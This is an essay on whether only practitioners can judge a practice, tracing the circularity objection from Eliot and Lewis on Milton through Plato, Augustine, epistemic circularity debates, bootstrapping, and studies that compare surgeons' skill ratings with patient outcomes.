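# Can only practitioners judge a practice? The circularity objection to expert-only judgement

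## The objection and the three comparisons that test it

Some people hold that only competent practitioners, those who do a thing well themselves, can judge work or competence in it. On this view, the expert-only claim, only poets can judge poetry, for instance, and only doctors can judge medical skill. The claim is attractive because anyone who has worked at a craft for years notices things in it that a spectator misses, and most people would rather have a surgeon's opinion of a surgeon than a neighbour's.

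The circularity objection is that nobody can apply the claim that only practitioners can judge a practice. An outsider who wants a sound verdict must first identify a competent judge, but on this view he cannot judge competence. An insider can do so if he is competent, but he must assume his own competence before he can rely on his opinion of it. This is a practical problem for anyone who must choose a referee, an examiner or a consultant in a field he does not know. Philosophers have worried about it since Plato, but its clearest modern statement came from a dispute about Milton.

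### A jury of poets

In 1936 the poet T. S. Eliot published an essay on Milton's verse, which is reprinted in Eliot's *Milton* (1968) with his 1947 lecture on Milton. He granted that Milton was a very great poet but accused him of damaging the English language. He argued that Milton's images were barely visual, that his sentences put sound ahead of meaning, and that poets were still struggling against his influence. Eliot expected protests from readers who object to any censure of a great poet, and he told them that the criticism was not for them. For what he had to say, "the only jury of judgment" was the ablest practising poets of his own time.

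C. S. Lewis, who taught literature at Oxford, answered Eliot in "Is Criticism Possible?", a short chapter of *A Preface to Paradise Lost* (Lewis, 1942). He openly used Eliot's words as an occasion to challenge a broader idea, that only poets can judge poetry, which he thought had been spreading for about a hundred years. He told Eliot much the same in a letter of February 1943, saying that whenever he disagreed with some widespread view about literature, he seemed to find that Eliot had expressed it most clearly. The lecture *C.S. Lewis on the very great evil of T.S. Eliots’ work* quotes the letter.

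The idea was in fact much more than a century old. In *Timber, or Discoveries Made Upon Men and Matter* (1641), Ben Jonson wrote that judging poets was the job only of poets, "and not of all poets, but the best". Swinburne quotes the note in *A study of Ben Jonson*.

### The outsider and the insider

Lewis applies Eliot's rule to himself. He is not one of the best contemporary poets, so he cannot judge Eliot's criticism of Milton and must ask the people who can. To ask them, he must know who they are. But whether Ezra Pound or W. H. Auden is a good poet is itself a question about poetry, and if Lewis's views on Milton are worthless, so are his views on Pound and Auden. Perhaps Eliot could give him the names, but that would help only if Eliot is himself a poet. Lewis thinks he is, but under the rule that opinion is worthless too. Pound and Auden can't vouch for Eliot either, because Lewis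 would first need somebody to vouch for them.

The trouble is a regress, in which each judge needs another judge to certify him. However far an outsider follows the series, he never reaches a judge he had independent reason to trust. He is no better off if the series forms a circle, with Eliot certifying Auden and Auden certifying Eliot, because bad poets who admired one another would give him the same testimonials. This is self-certification, which means using a competence, or a group's verdicts on its own members, to show that the same competence is present. Lewis compares the poets to an "Invisible Church", a theologian's term for the body of true believers, whose membership no human observer can establish.

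Lewis argues that poets themselves are in no better position. Eliot will accept the verdict of the best poets, and he recognises them because he is a poet. If he were not, his choice of jurors would be worth nothing. His choice therefore depends on his judgement "I am a poet". That judgement is itself criticism of his own poems, so by his own rule it counts only if he is a poet. He has to assume that he is a poet to be qualified to judge whether he is one. This is begging the question, which means assuming what the argument is meant to establish.

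An argument that begs the question can still have a true conclusion, and Eliot presumably was a poet. But a vain and hopeless versifier can use the same reasoning to conclude that he is a poet too, so reaching that conclusion is no evidence that it is true. Lewis argues that nobody of intellectual honour can rest his thought on so exposed a fallacy, so an honest poet would have to give up criticism altogether, of his own poems as well as his neighbour's. The literary world would be left as a collection of isolated minds, each of which has made itself an authority without noticing.

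Both halves of the argument depend on the premise that only good poets can tell whether someone is a good poet. If ordinary readers can tell, even roughly, who writes well, the circularity disappears, because the outsider can assemble his jury and the insider can get an opinion of his work from someone other than himself.

Eliot's 1936 sentence does not contain that premise. He named a jury for his own remarks, which were largely about Milton's effect on later poets. A reader could agree that working poets know most about that effect, choose the ablest of them by reading their books, and ask them, without any circularity. Jonson's version is circular because he reserved the judging of poets to the best poets, and judging poets includes deciding who the best ones are. Lewis therefore refutes the general notion, which was his stated aim. He is less fair when he writes as though Eliot had told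 him that his opinion of living poets was worthless. Eliot did not say that, although he also did not say how anyone else was to recognise the jurors.

### What both men were prepared to grant

After considering the claim in its strictest form, Lewis ends the chapter with a weaker one that he sees no need to deny. Other things being equal, a good poet is reasonably likely to say something more worth hearing than another person about the kinds of poetry he has written well and read with delight. Lewis adds in a parenthesis that other things are often not equal. These qualifications limit the poet's advantage to the kinds of poem he knows as both writer and reader, and make it a matter of likelihood. Having written good poems becomes one piece of evidence that a person is worth listening to, rather than a requirement for speaking. The weaker view avoids the circularity because it also gives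 a non-poet's opinion some weight. He can use that opinion to make a first, fallible choice of poets, then give extra weight to what they tell him.

Lewis still thought that judges need relevant knowledge, so he was not defending the untrained reader. One of his pupils, who knew neither Greek nor Hebrew, took Milton's preference for Hebrew lyric over Greek as proof of bad taste. Lewis thought that people who lacked either language, including himself because he had no Hebrew, should leave Milton to discuss the matter with his peers. He also held that nobody can judge a made thing, whether a corkscrew or a cathedral, before finding out what its maker meant it to do. A person can meet these demands for knowledge without ever having made a corkscrew or a poem, whereas the expert-only claim is a demand for performance.

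In *Milton the Christian* (1942), a Spectator review of Lewis's book, the reviewer called his argument against Eliot acute but wondered whether there was "some paradoxical truth in Mr. Eliot's fallacy, if that is what it is". The reviewer suggested that all readers, poets or not, must try to read poetry as if they were poets. This keeps something of Eliot's view but drops the requirement that judges be poets, since a person can read as a poet does without ever publishing a line. It doesn't explain how to tell who has learned to read that way, so it gives an outsider little help in finding a judge.

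Eliot had softened his position by 1947, when he told the British Academy in a lecture on Milton that the scholar and the practitioner should supplement each other's work in literary criticism. The practitioner criticises better if he has some scholarship, and the scholar if he has some experience of how hard it is to write verse. The scholar wants to understand a masterpiece in the world of its author, by learning what he had read, who had influenced him and what the temper of his age was, while the practitioner wants to know what use the poem is to people writing poems now. On this account neither could replace the other, and a jury of poets alone would be competent to judge only part of the case.

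The lecture also gives a reason to distrust such a jury that is unrelated to circularity. When young poets are trying to change the idiom of verse, Eliot says, they praise the dead poets who can help them and disparage those who cannot. He thinks this is inevitable and even right, and he describes his own generation's hostility to Milton in these terms. So his jury of 1936, the ablest practitioners of his time, would probably have included many people with a stake in the verdict. Even if an outsider could have identified these practitioners with certainty, their agreement might have reflected what they needed from the past more than what was in Milton.

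Eliot also revised his verdict on Milton, withdrawing the suggestions that Milton's influence had harmed earlier poets and that it must always do harm. Neither, he said, had any meaning by itself. He still thought that poets of twenty-five years before had been right to avoid Milton, but he now believed that poets could safely study him and benefit from it. He also still believed that practice confers authority. Samuel Johnson's remarks on poetry deserved respect, he said, because Johnson was himself a good poet, and a reader who did not know Johnson's poems could not judge the merits or limits of his criticism. But Eliot now saw limits to that authority, and he trusted Johnson's "specialized ear" much further on the blank verse of Johnson's own period than on Milton's.

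### The same problem in Plato and Augustine

Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) presents the outsider's half of the argument, using medicine as the example. Socrates is examining his companion Critias's definition of temperance, the Greek virtue of self-command and sound judgement. Critias defines it as a science of science, a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge and the lack of it. Such knowledge is attractive because rulers who had it could find out who knows what and give each task only to someone who understands it, so that a household or a state would run without error.

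Socrates grants for the sake of argument that a knowledge of knowledge is possible, and asks what use it would be. The sciences differ by subject: medicine is about health and disease, music about harmony, building about construction. A man who understands only knowledge as such can perhaps tell that another person knows something, but not what that person knows. To separate a real doctor from a pretender, he would have to find out whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is right, and nobody can do either without knowing medicine. So the examiner would have to be a doctor as well as temperate. Otherwise he can "only distinguish one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can", and if he has no craft he can distinguish nobody. Temperance therefore doesn't give him the promised general ability to find competent people. Plato lets Socrates keep a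 smaller benefit, which is that someone who has learned a subject and also has the knowledge of knowledge may test other people in that subject more surely than he otherwise would.

Plato is milder than Lewis in one respect, because Socrates assumes that craftsmen recognise their fellows and does not ask in this passage how a craftsman knows that he is one himself. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that nobody without medical knowledge can tell whether a treatment was right, which Critias accepts at once. He could have replied that a patient's family can see whether the patient recovered, but they would be judging the outcome, and Socrates was asking about the doctor's knowledge.

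Augustine, bishop of Hippo (354–430), explains the source of the difficulty more exactly in *On the Profit of Believing*. He asks how fools can find a wise man to obey when most men claim, at least indirectly, to be wise and they contradict one another. He argues that a sign helps a person recognise a thing only if he already knows what it is a sign of, and the fool does not know wisdom. A man can recognise gold and silver without owning any, because they come to him from outside, through the senses, but the mind sees wisdom within itself, so to see it is already to have it.

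The contrast with gold shows where the circle can be broken. If a competence produces something other people can see, there may be an outside check, which is a test of competence whose result can be read by someone who lacks that competence. For example, a man who cannot swim can see whether a swimmer reached the far bank. Augustinus holds that wisdom allows no such check. He may be too strict, since people often recognise good advice that they could not have thought of themselves. In any case, he concludes only that the fool cannot find the wise man "by most sure knowledge", so the fool might still find him with less than certainty.

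### Three maxims that look just as circular

Lewis saw that his argument might prove too much. He admits that Eliot could properly answer that the same apparently vicious circle appears in other maxims, which Lewis would find harder to reject: only a good man can judge goodness, only a rational man can judge reasonings, and only a doctor can judge medical skill. If the form of the expert-only claim is enough to refute it, these maxims fail too. But if even one of them is true and usable, the form is not enough, and Lewis's objection must depend partly on something particular to poetry.

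He calls the three comparisons "false parallels" and gives a separate reason for each. Doctors can judge the skill that went into a treatment, but the value of the result is a separate question. Bad conduct is voluntary and in time blinds the conscience, while a bad poet is usually doing his best. A criticism of an argument is itself an argument, but a criticism of a tragedy is not a tragedy.

Lewis needs all three replies because each rests on a different principle. The reply about medicine depends on a distinction between the work and its purpose, the reply about goodness on a theory of how people lose their moral judgement, and the reply about reasoning on a point of logic. Any one could fail without affecting the others, so each maxim needs its own test. For medicine, the question is how much of a doctor's competence shows in results that a layman can assess. For goodness, it is whether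 bad people are worse judges, and whether anyone can establish this without first deciding who the bad people are. Reasoning looks the hardest to test, since any test of it must use reasoning.

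## Working out whether a claim is circular and whether the circle matters

The three maxims have the same form as the claim about poets, so one version of the objection applies to all of them. Here, an outsider to a practice is anyone who lacks competence in it.

1. Only a competent practitioner can judge work or competence in the practice.
2. An outsider is not a competent practitioner.
3. So an outsider cannot judge who is competent (from 1 and 2).
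4. An outsider who wants a sound verdict must get it from a competent practitioner, and to choose one he must judge who is competent.
5. So an outsider cannot find a judge, except by luck (from 3 and 4).
6. A practitioner may rely on his own verdicts only if he has first established that he is competent.
7. His verdict on his own competence counts only if he is competent (from 1).
8. So he must assume that he is competent in order to establish it (from 6 and 7).
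9. Anyone who asks a second person to certify a judge needs a reason to trust the certifier, and only a competent practitioner could supply it (from 1).
10. So the certifying goes on for ever, or comes back to someone already in the series, or stops at someone whom nobody has certified.

Lines 1 to 5 cover the outsider's inability to find judges, lines 6 to 8 cover the insider's begging of the question, and lines 9 and 10 cover the regress of certifiers. A reader can analyse an expert-only claim by putting the practice into line 1 and checking how much of the rest still follows.

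Line 1 claims both that only practitioners can judge a piece of work and that only they can judge competence, so the first thing to settle is whether the speaker means both. Someone who says that only surgeons can judge an operation may mean just that nobody else can tell whether the surgeon cut in the right place. He may agree that a hospital manager has other ways of finding out which surgeons are good. In that case the words "or competence" drop out of line 1, line 3 no longer follows, and there is no circularity.

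If he does, the outsider's charge holds, although it isn't strictly a charge of circularity, since the outsider only lacks something he needs. The insider's charge is one of circularity, but it depends on line 6, which isn't part of the expert-only claim. That claim is about who can judge, and it doesn't require a judge to establish his competence first. Lewis added that requirement when he made Eliot's choice of jurors depend on the judgement "I am a poet".

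For the regress, the third outcome in line 10 is normal in every field. Certification always stops somewhere, and what matters is whether the person relying on it has any reason to trust the point where it stops.

### Sound verdicts and proofs of competence

Line 6 is too strong, because a judge must be competent to reach a sound verdict but need not have proved his competence first. A man with normal hearing can tell that the telephone is ringing before anyone has tested his ears. Similarly, a poet with a good ear can correctly notice that the fourth line of a sonnet is lifeless, even if he has never asked himself whether he is a poet.

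The circle undermines the proof, since Lewis's hopeless versifier could offer the same one. But the poet's verdicts are still good, because he has the ear for poetry that the versifier lacks. Lewis's conclusion that an honest poet would have to give up criticism therefore doesn't follow.

A good reply on Lewis's behalf is that he was writing as someone told to defer to a jury, and whoever appoints a jury needs proof, or at least some evidence, that its members are competent. An editor whose two referees contradict each other gains nothing from one of them being competent if she cannot tell which. The poet is in the same position when he seriously wonders whether he is any good. So line 6 is false of a judge whose competence nobody is questioning, but true, or nearly true, of anyone who has to decide whether to trust him.

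### Alston's track-record argument

Philosophers who study knowledge have argued about the same distinction in a more basic case, judgement by the senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether anyone can justifiably believe that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it mostly yields true beliefs in the situations people normally meet.

The simplest way to support that belief is to compile a track record, a list of a judge's past verdicts and what turned out to be true. Someone once believed, from looking, that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was. Another time, someone believed there was a tree in front of him, and there was. If the list is long and varied, and 97% of the beliefs on it are true, we can conclude by ordinary induction that perception is reliable.

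The difficulty is in the words "and there was", because somebody has to look out of the window to fill them in. A camera doesn't avoid this, since somebody has to look at the photograph, and a chain of instruments still ends with a person reading a dial.

Alston calls this epistemic circularity, which means defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. He distinguishes it from logical circularity, where the conclusion appears among the premises. The premises here are about goldfinches and trees, not reliability. But if a critic keeps asking why the premises should be accepted, eventually the only answer is that perception is reliable. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from it. He thought it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too.

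He then argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing what his senses seem to show him unless he has a strong reason not to. Then he is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch, even if he has never considered whether perception is reliable. The other premises are justified in the same way and the induction is sound, so he gains a new justification for believing that perception is reliable.

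A critic may say that looking is not enough unless the person is also justified in believing that looking is reliable. Alston replies that this demand has no natural end, because looking and the justified belief together form a new condition, which needs support by the same reasoning. Sooner or later some condition has to be sufficient simply because it holds. Alston asks why, if this must happen "at some point", it could not happen "at the outset", with looking alone.

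Alston's distinction between being justified and justifying applies to the poet's verdict and his proof of it. A person can be justified without having argued for anything, whereas justifying is something he does. The circle rules out only an extreme form of justifying, in which a person shows that he is justified in every premise he uses, and then in every premise he used to show that. Anyone who tries this with perception soon has to cite the reliability of perception as a premise, and the circle becomes a logical one. Alston thought that no belief could pass this test, so poets are no worse off than anyone else for failing it.

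He also conceded that an epistemically circular argument can persuade only people who already rely on the source, at least in practice. This hardly matters for perception, because everybody relies on it, but it matters a great deal for judges. In Alston's terms, the expert-only claim makes practitioners' judgement a basic source that only practitioners possess. A poet who already trusts his ear in practice might use its track record to form the explicit belief that it is good. An outsider who has never relied on that ear, and has no other reason to trust it, gets no reason from a record compiled by using it.

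Alston came to worry more about defending a source of belief by relying on that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his later remark that to do this is "to offer a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer who checks each vision by looking into the ball again will compile as good a record as anyone. People who ask whether a source is reliable usually want to separate the trustworthy sources from the rest, and an argument that can be made for both kinds cannot do that.

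Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that circularity creates a social problem. They hold that one person gives another a reason only if the other could recognise it as a reason from what she already accepts, and a circular argument fails that condition whenever the source it defends is in dispute. They think people in a civil society should be able to answer challenges to their sources at least some of the time, particularly when a practical decision depends on the answer. They have fundamental sources like perception in mind, but appointing a jury is a practical decision too. A poet who has lost a prize may reasonably ask why these people were the judges, and the judges' own opinion that they are good at judging does not answer the question.

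### Bergmann's line between harmless and harmful circles

The epistemologist Michael Bergmann tried to work out which epistemic circles are harmful. Bondy (2011) sets out Bergmann's view in *Against epistemic circularity* in order to attack it. In Bergmann's example, a juror doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy. A second juror says he overheard Hank claiming to be trustworthy, and the first juror says he is convinced.

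Nobody defends the juror's reasoning, and Bergmann thinks it fails because the juror was already in doubt. On this view, epistemic circularity is malignant when a person seriously questions or doubts the source of a belief, or ought to, and benign otherwise. Bergmann wants to allow some benign cases because, he argues, anyone who rejects scepticism and thinks people can be justified in some beliefs without inferring them from others has to accept some circles. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he concedes that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about his own faculties, but he thinks they rarely need to, because people don't have such doubts.

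Bondy objects that removing the doubt doesn't improve the argument. Suppose a trusting juror has never doubted Hank and has no reason to. He begins to wonder what grounds there are for trusting Hank, and someone tells him that Hank vouches for himself. Bondy thinks it obvious that the juror has no more reason to trust Hank than before. He also finds it odd that, on Bergmann's view, a sceptic who cannot justify trusting his own faculties could do so if he reflected less and stopped worrying.

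Lynch and Silva raise the difficulty that anyone sophisticated enough to construct a track-record argument for perception can also see that perception must be unreliable if some conflicting way of forming beliefs is reliable. If noticing this were enough to oblige a person to suspend judgement, the benign cases would disappear for most people interested in the argument.

Bondy explains the problem without mentioning doubt, saying that evidence gives no reason to believe something if it would look the same were the thing false. A person with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk and notices nothing sour has learned nothing about the milk. Checking a source's track record using only that source has the same flaw, because the record would look as good for a crystal ball as for eyesight.

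In a commentary published with Bondy's paper, Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander object that this rule would leave nobody with any reason to believe in the ordinary world, because our experiences would be the same if a demon were systematically deceiving our senses. They are also unsure about the Hank example. If Hank were a stranger in the street who admitted to being bad at directions, most people would trust his directions less. Consistency suggests that they should trust him slightly more if he says he is good at them.

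For someone choosing a judge, this dispute matters less than it may seem. He is asking whether the judge is reliable, so he starts from doubt, and Bergmann and Bondy agree that in that case the judge's own word is not enough.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Circular arguments can be faulty even when there is no doubter to persuade. Jonathan Vogel invented a case of this kind. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes it as a counterexample to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. A driver called Roxanne has a car with a good fuel gauge, but she has never tested it and has no justification for believing that it is or isn't reliable.

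One morning she sees that the gauge reads "full" and comes to believe that the tank is full. She combines these into the belief that, on this occasion, the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full. She does the same on many other days, at other levels, and never records a mismatch. She then concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Her eyesight, the gauge and induction are all reliable, so under reliabilism every step of her reasoning is justified, and so is her conclusion. Vogel calls this way of reasoning bootstrapping. He thinks it absurd that anyone could learn that a gauge is reliable this way, and he takes this to be a fault in reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody in the story doubts the gauge, so the problem cannot be that the reasoning fails to persuade.

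Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism, to any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. On such a theory, they can collect this knowledge and then use it to conclude that the source is reliable. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge.

Opinions differ about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, defends a qualified version of the view that consulting a questionable source on its own reliability is not specially bad, because it is wrong to trust such a source on any subject. If he is right, the trouble with a questionable gauge begins when Roxanne relies on it to conclude that the tank is full, before she tries to check the gauge. This matters to a selection committee, because a panel whose competence is in doubt needs support for its verdicts on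 other people as much as for its verdicts on itself.

### The problem of the criterion

The obvious way to block Roxanne's reasoning leads to a circle. It requires people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. To find out whether it is reliable, they need to know that some of its results are true, and they would have to learn that from the same source or from one they had certified earlier. Nobody has an endless supply of sources, so they eventually have to rely on one they are still trying to certify.

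This is a version of the ancient problem of the criterion. *Epistemology, Circularity in* (Lemos 2005) gives Roderick Chisholm's modern statement of the problem as a pair of questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? If we need each answer to get the other, we can have neither. For judges, the corresponding questions are who judges well, and how anyone can recognise a person who does.

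Chisholm described three responses. The sceptic accepts that each answer depends on the other and gives up on both. The methodist adopts a criterion first and counts as knowledge whatever passes it. The particularist starts with cases he is sure of, such as that he was alive yesterday, and works out a criterion that fits them. He rejects any criterion that implies he does not know he was alive yesterday.

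Chisholm preferred particularism, which is by far the most useful of the three for choosing judges. A methodist who decides in advance that a good critic is one with a doctorate cannot discover that this criterion is bad, whereas a particularist can test it against cases. But the particularist must already know the right verdict in a few cases, and if line 1 is true, an outsider knows it in none. An outsider therefore cannot be a particularist and also accept the expert-only claim in its strict form, though he can if he accepts only the weaker view that Lewis was willing to grant.

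Some philosophers accept the circle. Ernest Sosa, as Lemos reports, holds that epistemic circularity is unavoidable once we reflect far enough on our sources of belief, and he grants that a crystal-ball gazer could have a perfectly coherent picture of his own reliability. In Sosa's view, our beliefs about perception and memory are still better than the gazer's beliefs about the ball, because our sources are in fact reliable and his is not. That may well be the right account of the difference, but it doesn't help the editor with two referees, because she doesn't know which of them is reliable.

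### What a check is worth

The editor needs a result that she would be more likely to see if the referee were good than if he were bad. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the referee is good, divided by its probability if he is bad. The editor updates her opinion by multiplying the odds that he is good by this ratio.

Suppose Roxanne has no idea whether her gauge is good, so she gives it a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. She then checks it against its own readings. The gauge is certain to agree with itself whether it is good or bad, because she takes the level in the tank from the gauge in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her odds stay at 1 to 1 however many times she repeats the check. The phrase "no-lose epistemology", from Titelbaum's subtitle, describes her procedure well.

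Suppose she now has a dipstick. It agrees with a good gauge 95% of the time, because a sloping driveway or a careless reading occasionally throws it off, and with a bad gauge 20% of the time, by chance. Each agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. If she starts out 50% confident that the gauge is good, one agreement raises that to about 83%, a second to about 96%, and a third to about 99%, which is odds of 4.75 × 4.75 × 4.75, or roughly 107 to 1. If she had started at 10%, three agreements would have raised it to about 92%.

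A disagreement would count against her. Its ratio is 0.05 / 0.80, or one sixteenth, so if it came first, it would lower her from 50% to about 6%.

The calculation makes two assumptions that often fail when the thing being tested is a person. The first is that the three agreements are independent. If she dips the tank three times just after filling it, a gauge stuck at "full" will agree every time, so the second and third agreements add almost no evidence. The second assumption is that the dipstick doesn't depend on the gauge. If she marked it by copying the gauge's readings, it will agree with a bad gauge as often as with a good one, and the ratio falls back towards 1. The same problem arises when a critic's judgement is checked against that of a second critic who learned his taste from the first.

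The dipstick has to agree with good gauges more often than with bad ones, and Roxanne needs a reason to think it does that didn't come from the gauge. She doesn't need proof that the dipstick is perfect, and she doesn't have to check it against something else, at least until somebody gives a reason to doubt it.

The same arithmetic explains why intuitions about Hank conflict. Suppose that 95% of reliable guides say they are reliable when asked, and that 90% of unreliable ones do. If we start with a 50% chance that Hank is reliable, his saying so raises it to about 51%. Delaplante and Alexander are therefore right that his word might count for something, and Bondy is right that it can't be relied on. But if Hank says he is unreliable, the chance falls to about 33%, because unreliable guides say this twice as often as reliable ones (10% against 5%). So a guide's admission that he is unreliable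 can be good evidence even when his claim to be reliable would be almost none.

We can assess any check on a judge by asking whether an incompetent judge could have passed it. If he would have passed as easily as a competent one, passing is no evidence of competence, however often anyone repeats the check. If he could have passed but probably wouldn't have, passing is some evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how much.

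It helps to specify the kind of incompetence. No check excludes every kind, and the demon who fools everybody would pass them all, but an editor is worried about referees who are lazy, partial or out of date. Checks that catch one of these faults may miss another. Alvin Goldman, cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that people would notice if vision were unreliable at random, because it would produce a mass of contradictions, but might not notice if it were systematically wrong. Similarly, a driver can tell that a gauge is faulty if its needle jumps about while the car is parked, but would need a dipstick to discover that it always reads a quarter too high.

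Examining a source's own output can sometimes help to assess its reliability. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends using a witness's testimony critically to assess that witness, provided the testimony is rich, but condemns believing that a witness is reliable solely because he says he is. A muddled witness has many chances to contradict himself in three hours of testimony, so consistency over that time counts slightly in a witness's favour. However, a witness who has carefully rehearsed a false story could also stay consistent for three hours.

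## Judging a skill: who can tell a good doctor

Suppose a surgeon replaces a man's worn-out hip. Another surgeon who watched could say whether she cut and fitted well. Six months later, anyone can see whether the man walks without a stick. But only he can say whether the operation was worth having, because he hoped to play bowls again and still can't bend far enough. So there are three things to judge: the skill of the work, its result, and the worth of that result to the patient. The result doesn't always reflect the skill, since a skilful operation may fail because the patient is very ill, and a clumsy one may succeed because the patient is healthy.

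Lewis based his reply about medicine on a simpler version of this distinction. He conceded that only the skilled can judge skill, but denied that this makes them judges of what it produces. Cooks can say whether a dish took skill, but their opinion on whether it is worth eating has no particular value. Similarly, poets who have tried the same kind of verse can tell us whether it is hard to write like Milton, but not whether reading Milton is a valuable experience. Lewis asks who could endure a doctrine that let only dentists say whether our teeth ache and only cobblers say whether our shoes hurt.

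Lewis concedes more than he seems to when he grants that only the skilled can judge skilfulness. If he is right, an outsider still can't pick out the skilled by watching them work, and the regress of certifiers returns. But if a cook's dishes are good night after night, a diner has reason to think she is skilled, even if he has no idea how she does it. Lewis doesn't make this inference from results to skill, because he only wanted to protect the ordinary reader's right to an opinion of Milton, but someone choosing a doctor depends on it.

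Lewis's examples also favour the layman. A toothache is a sensation, so the patient is the final judge of it. He is also the authority on what a result is worth, but he can't always tell what the result is. Decay that hasn't reached the nerve doesn't hurt, so he may feel fine and be wrong about the state of his teeth.

### Makers, users and the educated amateur

In the *Politics*, Aristotle needed a similar distinction to answer whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and call them to account. He had in mind the constitution of the Athenian lawgiver Solon. Under it, mostly poor citizens elected and inspected officials who came mainly from the wealthy (Hatzistavrou 2021, *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*). Aristotle thought it dangerous to let these citizens hold the great offices, so he had to explain how they could be fit to oversee the people who did.

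Aristotle states the expert-only case first, using medicine. Only someone who could have healed a patient can judge whether the doctor did, so doctors should answer to doctors, and people in other professions to their peers. Likewise, geometers should choose a geometer, and those who can steer should choose a pilot. Some laymen may have some ability to choose, but they can't choose better than those who know.

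In the same argument, Aristotle contradicts the strict form of the claim by recognising three kinds of physician: the ordinary practitioner, the physician of a higher class, and the intelligent man who has studied the art. People credit this third man with the power of judging "quite as much as" they credit the professionals, although he may never have treated anyone. A pathologist who examines the tissue a surgeon has removed is a rough modern equivalent. She can often tell whether the surgeon took out the whole tumour, without ever having performed the operation. An outsider must still find out who has studied properly, so the circularity remains, but he has more judges to choose from, and some of them have no operations of their own to defend.

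Aristotle then gives two answers to the expert-only case. First, many people together may judge as well as the experts, or better, even if each alone is a worse judge. Second, in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

The users in Aristotle's examples are not all laymen. A guest needs no training to judge a feast, but a pilot is trained and has handled many rudders, and few people would ask a passenger to judge one instead. Aristotle doesn't say whether medicine is one of the arts that users can judge, since he mentions doctors in the objection and the house, rudder and feast in his reply. A patient resembles the master of the house because he lives with the result and notices things that the maker would not. But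 he has his gall bladder out only once, so he can't compare the operation with another, and he may not notice a fault for years, just as a house can look sound for ten years on bad foundations.

### Surgeons who rate surgeons

An outsider can test whether surgeons can judge one another's skill by comparing their ratings with a result that can be understood without surgical training. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, did this with 20 surgeons in Michigan who performed gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for severe obesity that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. Each surgeon submitted one representative video of their own operating. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5 on several aspects of technique. The researchers then compared the ratings with complication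 rates among 10,343 patients, using an externally audited register and adjusting for the patients' risks.

The average ratings ran from 2.6 to 4.8, a wide spread for qualified specialists. Patients of surgeons in the bottom quarter had complications in 14.5% of cases, against 5.2% in the top quarter. They were also more likely to need another operation (3.4% against 1.6%) and to return to hospital (6.3% against 2.7%). Mortality was 0.26% against 0.05%, but this comparison rests on few deaths, since even the higher rate would mean only 27 in 10,343 operations.

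This is the most useful kind of evidence on the circularity objection. The raters saw only a video, and their ratings could not affect how many patients later had a leak or an infection. If they had been rewarding a fashionable style, their low ratings would probably not have matched high complication rates. So someone who can't judge stitching can use complication rates to check whether surgeons can. He can then rely with some confidence on their judgement of someone who has no results yet, such as a trainee.

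Some of what the raters noticed may have been how much practice each surgeon had. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports that surgeons with low skill ratings did about 53 bypasses a year, compared with about 157 for those with high ratings. Anyone can ask a surgeon how many operations she does, so an outsider may get some of the same information without raters.

Because deaths are rare, a hospital can start to distinguish between surgeons sooner by counting complications. A surgeon who does 53 bypasses a year and loses 0.26% of her patients will have one death about every seven years, so a hospital will learn almost nothing from her death count for a long time. But she would have about eight complications a year at the higher complication rate in the study and about three at the lower, and a hospital could start to tell the difference within a few years.

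The study covered only 20 surgeons and one operation. A letter to the journal that published it, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that gastric bypass technique is fairly standard and that the finding might not hold for other types of surgery. Later evidence generally supports the finding but also partly supports this objection.

*Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) searched 1,513 articles and found only seven studies that compared observed technique in real operations with patients' outcomes. Each covered a different type of operation. In the combined results of six of them, better-rated technique went with about 63% lower odds of postoperative complications (odds ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). None of the seven found that higher skill went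 with worse outcomes. But the Michigan bypass study supplied more than half of the 17,932 operations, and the combined results for mortality and infection were not statistically significant.

One of the seven, on British surgeons learning keyhole bowel surgery, is encouraging because it used a pass mark, and a hospital deciding whether a surgeon may operate alone needs this kind of yes-or-no verdict. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* reports that 8.7% of that study's patients had complications when the surgeon's videos had passed, compared with 25% when they had failed.

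The ratings don't transfer well between operations, however. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* used surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass to predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, an obesity operation that removes much of the stomach without rerouting the intestine. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group, although the top-rated surgeons were faster, at 76 minutes against 88. Lewis limited the poets' authority in the same way when he said they should have experience in the same kind of composition.

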